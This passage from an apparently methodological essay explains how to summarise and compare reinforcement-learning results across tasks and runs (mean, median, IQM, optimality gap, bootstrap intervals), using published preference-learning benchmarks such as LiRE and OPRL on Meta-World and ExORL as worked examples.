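| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
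| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

The *mean* of the four task averages is 1.05, which makes the method appear to reach the target, but without task D it would be 0.57. The *median* is the middle task average or, with an even number of tasks, the point halfway between the middle two. Here it is 0.65, and it would still be 0.65 if every run on task A scored 0.

The standard *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools the scores from all 12 runs, drops the lowest three and the highest three, and averages the other six, which gives 0.72. Averaging the middle two of the four task averages instead gives 0.65, so researchers should state which version they use.

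The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target $\gamma$, usually 1. With $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each,

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(\gamma-x_{m,n},\,0).$$

The gap here is 0.33, and lower is better. Task D adds nothing to the gap, so high scores on task D can't make up for failures on task A.

A *performance profile* is a curve that shows the share of runs scoring above each value $\tau$. In the example, 75% of runs score above 0.5 and 25% score above 1. If one method's curve is never below another's, that method is at least as good on the mean, the IQM and the optimality gap. If the curves cross, which method ranks higher can depend on which summary is used.

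The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks, with a tie counting as half a win. It ignores the size of each win. Suppose a rival scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on task A. Both methods average 0.40 there, but the first wins only three of the nine pairings of runs.

A *bootstrap interval* shows how much a summary might change with new runs. A program draws three times, with replacement, from each task's three runs, so task A might contribute 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. It then recalculates the summary, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap is *stratified* because the program draws from each task separately. Three runs allow only ten different draws per task, and Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from so few runs are too narrow.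 With ten runs, the intervals for the median and the IQM were about right.

### How far rankings depend on a few lucky runs

To measure how much luck affects reported scores, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. The team repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 runs to see what other papers might have reported with different luck.

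Many published medians were far too high or too low. The algorithm OTR had a better published median than DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. The median also shifts systematically with the number of runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, which is more than half of SPR's 0.08 lead over one of its rivals, while the expected interquartile mean (IQM) differed by 0.006.

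They also compared SPR with an imaginary copy whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the IQM.

The same problem affects the Control Suite. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine algorithms on six of its tasks and found that most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several algorithms reported to be better than others had only a 50% to 70% probability of outperforming them. None of these algorithms learned from preferences. Learning from preferences adds further variation between runs, so PbRL may well need more runs.

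Researchers still have to choose a summary statistic, however many runs they do. On 55 Atari games with long training, the ranking of the algorithms depended on whether they were compared by mean, median, IQM or optimality gap. In James Bond, two algorithms had normalised scores above 50, where 1 is human level. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, nearly as much as human-level play on the other 54 combined.

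### Three methods in four orders

Choi and colleagues print the success rates of seven preference methods on eight Meta-World tasks, with 500 labels and six runs. Three of them are close on average:

| Success rate (%) | OPRL | Preference Transformer | Plain reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 12.1 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| Box Close | 4.7 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| Dial Turn | 54.3 | 68.7 | 50.2 |
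| Sweep | 94.1 | 43.1 | 79.8 |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sweep Into | 25.9 | 20.5 | 24.8 |
| Drawer Open | 94.1 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| Lever Pull | 54.7 | 82.4 | 50.5 |
| **Mean** | 42.5 | 40.9 | 40.4 |
| **Median** | 40.1 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| **IQM** | 36.8 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| **Average shortfall from 50%** | 19.6 | 20.3 | 19.4 |

OPRL has the highest mean and median, Preference Transformer has the highest IQM, and the plain reward model has the smallest shortfall from 50%. Even the mean and the median disagree about second place. (The IQM and the shortfall here use task averages, because the paper doesn't print individual runs, so they only illustrate the problem. The 50% target is arbitrary too.)

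The methods' summary scores differ by at most about seven points, but their scores on single tasks differ by much more. OPRL beats Preference Transformer by 51 points on Sweep and loses to it by 28 on Lever Pull. Without Sweep, Preference Transformer has the highest mean, 40.6 against 35.2 for OPRL and 34.8 for the plain model. Without Lever Pull, Preference Transformer has the lowest mean, 35.0 against 40.8 for OPRL and 39.0 for the plain model. Someone choosing a method for a task like Lever Pull would learn much more from the scores on that task than from any of the averages.

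A method with a large lead ranks first whichever summary is used. LiRE ranks first on all four, and SeqRank ranks second. LiRE has a mean of 74.8, a median of 78.3 and an IQM of 75.7, while SeqRank has 50.3, 45.6 and 48.1. However, when Choi and colleagues gave SeqRank the linear reward formula that LiRE uses, its mean rose to 61.8, so nearly half of LiRE's lead in mean score in the main comparison comes from the formula and not from the longer ranked lists.

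### What happens when the suite includes datasets that don't need a reward

On some offline datasets, an agent does well with any reward because of the survival instinct. All methods then get similar scores, and including those scores in an average shrinks the differences that labels make on other datasets.

Suppose Choi and colleagues had added eight such datasets to their eight tasks, and every method scored 95 on each of them, as did an agent trained on zeros. LiRE's lead over the plain reward model would change as follows:

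| LiRE's lead (points) | Eight tasks | With eight insensitive datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| IQM of task averages | 41.8 | 9.1 |
| Median | 40.8 | 0.0 |

Doubling the number of tasks halves the lead in mean score, as expected. The lead in IQM shrinks by more than three-quarters, and the lead in median score disappears. The IQM and median discard unusual scores, which in the enlarged suite come from the tasks where the labels matter, so choosing a robust summary makes this problem worse.

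Adding insensitive datasets moves the probability of improvement towards 50%, because two methods that perform equally well on such a dataset each win about half the time. If LiRE had a 90% chance of beating the plain model on the original tasks, its chance on the enlarged suite would be 70%.

The plain model's mean would rise from 40.4 to 67.7, and the mean of the best wrong reward on each task would rise from 10.4 to 52.7. A reader who saw only the 67.7 could not tell that most of it required no labels. Printing the wrong-reward average next to it solves this. Averaging the sensitive and insensitive datasets separately also helps.

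### Several tasks from one robot

An average over tasks counts each task equally, even if some of them are nearly the same. In two of Choi and colleagues' tasks, the arm presses a button from above, and the only difference is that one has a wall in the way. Together these tasks account for half of LiRE's lead over the plain model. Counting them as a single task reduces the lead from 34.4 to 29.6 points. This doesn't change the conclusion here, but the same adjustment could easily reverse a smaller lead.

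Related tasks can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the ExORL experiments of Yang and colleagues, OPRL scores higher than LiRE on 14 of 16 tasks. If the methods were equally good and the tasks independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 240 experiments. But the 16 tasks use only four bodies, and all four tasks for a body use the same recordings. If something about the walker recordings suits OPRL, it probably helps on standing, walking, running and flipping. OPRL leads on three of the four bodies, and two equally good methods would produce a 3–1 or 4–0 split more than half the time.

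This means that the experiment has tested the comparison on four sets of recordings, not 16. The methods may still differ in quality, since OPRL's leads on the quadruped and the point mass are large. Similarly, D4RL's hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah often appear with three datasets each, but they are only three robots.

Averaging within each robot first and then across robots weights every robot equally. This doesn't change the mean in a balanced suite such as Yang and colleagues', but in a suite with five hopper datasets and one maze, it keeps the hopper scores from dominating the mean.

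### When one task fails completely

FB-PbRL, Yang and colleagues' method, steers a point through a four-room maze to one of four goals. It scores 926.6, 597.8 and 752.8 on three of the goals and 6.2 on the one at the bottom right. The average is 570.8, but only the second task's score is close to that. Someone who needs the point to reach all four rooms would most want to know about the failure.

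The IQM would hide the failure completely. With five runs on each of four goals, it drops the lowest five of the 20 runs, almost certainly the five for the bottom-right goal, so it would be the same whether those runs had scored 0 or 200. The failure does show up in the optimality gap, which is 429 points with a target of 1,000. The bottom-right goal accounts for 248 of those points.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another measure for such cases, the mean of the lowest quarter of runs. Here it would be about 6, which makes the failure hard to overlook. On a performance profile, the same failure appears as a steep drop near zero, because a quarter of the runs score no higher than that.

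A low score on a task may also reflect the data more than the method. Yang and colleagues point out that the recordings seldom reach the bottom-right room. Even methods that used the true reward for 10,000 recorded steps scored at most 236 on this goal, and the best competing method using preferences scored 78. A low score there is therefore weak evidence against learning from labels, although it still matters if the aim is to deploy the whole system. It is better to report the average with and without this task than to drop the task after seeing the result.

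### Intervals over runs and over tasks

The meaning of a 95% interval depends on what is resampled. Resampling runs shows how much the result might change if someone repeated the experiment on the same tasks, while resampling tasks shows how much it might change on other tasks of the same kind. Agarwal and colleagues mainly recommend resampling runs. When they also resampled the Atari games, the intervals became much wider.

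The individual runs behind Choi and colleagues' table aren't printed, but rough intervals are possible if the ± values are standard deviations between the six runs:

| Difference in mean success rate | Estimate | Interval over runs | Interval over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRL minus Preference Transformer | 1.6 | −3 to 6 | −18 to 21 |
| LiRE minus plain reward model | 34.4 | 30 to 39 | 11 to 57 |

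These intervals use normal and $t$ approximations in place of the bootstrap. The data don't show whether OPRL or Preference Transformer is better on these eight tasks, or on others. LiRE's lead over the plain model is clear in both columns, but the size of that lead on new tasks is very uncertain. The interval over tasks may still be too narrow, since its calculation assumes the two button tasks are unrelated.

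Both columns show intervals for the *difference* between the two methods' scores. Over tasks, the separate intervals are 60 to 90 for LiRE and 11 to 70 for the plain model. Their overlap doesn't rule out a clear difference, because most of their width comes from some tasks being harder than others for both methods. Subtracting the two scores on each task first removes much of that variation, and the resulting interval excludes zero.

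Agarwal and colleagues also recommend computing an interval for the difference between two algorithms when their separate intervals overlap. In their Atari comparison with five runs, for example, the interval for DrQ's improvement in median score over DER ran from 0.01 to 0.21. The interval for SPR's improvement over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, which includes zero, so five runs are too few to tell whether SPR is better.

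An experimenter can pair the runs too, by giving both methods the same labelled pairs in run 1, the same new set in run 2, and so on. Luck in the choice of pairs then affects both methods, and the bootstrap should draw the paired runs together. Runs can't be paired this way for methods that choose their own pairs.

### Whether to average at all

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, advises researchers to focus less on aggregate performance and to analyse each game separately. Castro compares two Atari algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of games, using the IQM and stratified bootstrap intervals, and the ranking changes greatly with the subset. Omi and colleagues found the same when they drew subsets of offline datasets. Intervals over runs don't account for this effect, because they treat the set of tasks as fixed.

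Castro also objects to what an average leaves out. Sensitivity to settings varies from game to game, so an overall ranking partly reflects how well the settings happen to suit the chosen games. Researchers ultimately want methods that work on new problems, rather than high Atari scores for their own sake, and for that they need to know where a method helps and why.

Agarwal and colleagues defend aggregates mainly on statistical grounds. Reliable bootstrap intervals for a single Atari game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, while intervals for an aggregate over 26 games needed 5 to 10. They also find large tables of means and standard deviations hard to read. No algorithm in their Control Suite comparison was best on every task, so comparing the algorithms would have been difficult without some kind of average.

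The two positions are closer than they seem. Castro co-wrote the 2021 paper and still refers readers to it for advice on intervals and score distributions. That paper also warns that no single aggregate is sufficient and recommends that researchers publish every run.

Castro's advice is easy to follow in PbRL because a table of 8 or 16 tasks is short enough to read, and it can be more informative than any average. LiRE gains between 24 and 79 points on the six tasks where the plain model succeeds about half the time or less. It gains almost nothing on Sweep and Drawer Open, where the plain model already reaches 80% and 98%. This suggests that ranked lists and the linear formula are worth using mainly when ordinary comparisons fail, which the average gain of 34.4 points doesn't show.

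But with five or six runs per task, some patterns in the per-task scores will be due to chance. If two methods are equally good on eight independent tasks, there is a 29% chance that one of them will lead on at least six. Testing each task separately at the usual 5% level gives a 34% chance of at least one false positive. A paper therefore needs to report an average with a confidence interval alongside the per-task scores, as a check on claims about single tasks.

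### A way to report both

1. Print the result for every task, with the scores for the true reward and the best wrong reward beside it, and publish the score of every run.
2. Choose the main summary and the grouping of related tasks before running the comparison. Don't average success rates with D4RL scores, as Luu and colleagues did.
3. Compare the two most important methods by their difference on each task. Give the average difference with one interval over runs and another over tasks or robots.
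4. Add the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, or name the tasks on which the method fails.
5. Recalculate every average from the printed rows, then leave out each task in turn. If the winner changes, say which task decides it.

The summary could read: "LiRE's success rate is on average 34.4 points higher than the plain reward model's (95% interval 30 to 39 over runs, 11 to 57 over tasks). The difference ranges from −2.3 points on Sweep to 79.0 on Button Press Topdown Wall. LiRE averages 74.8%, compared with 86.1% for the true reward and 10.4% for the best wrong reward."
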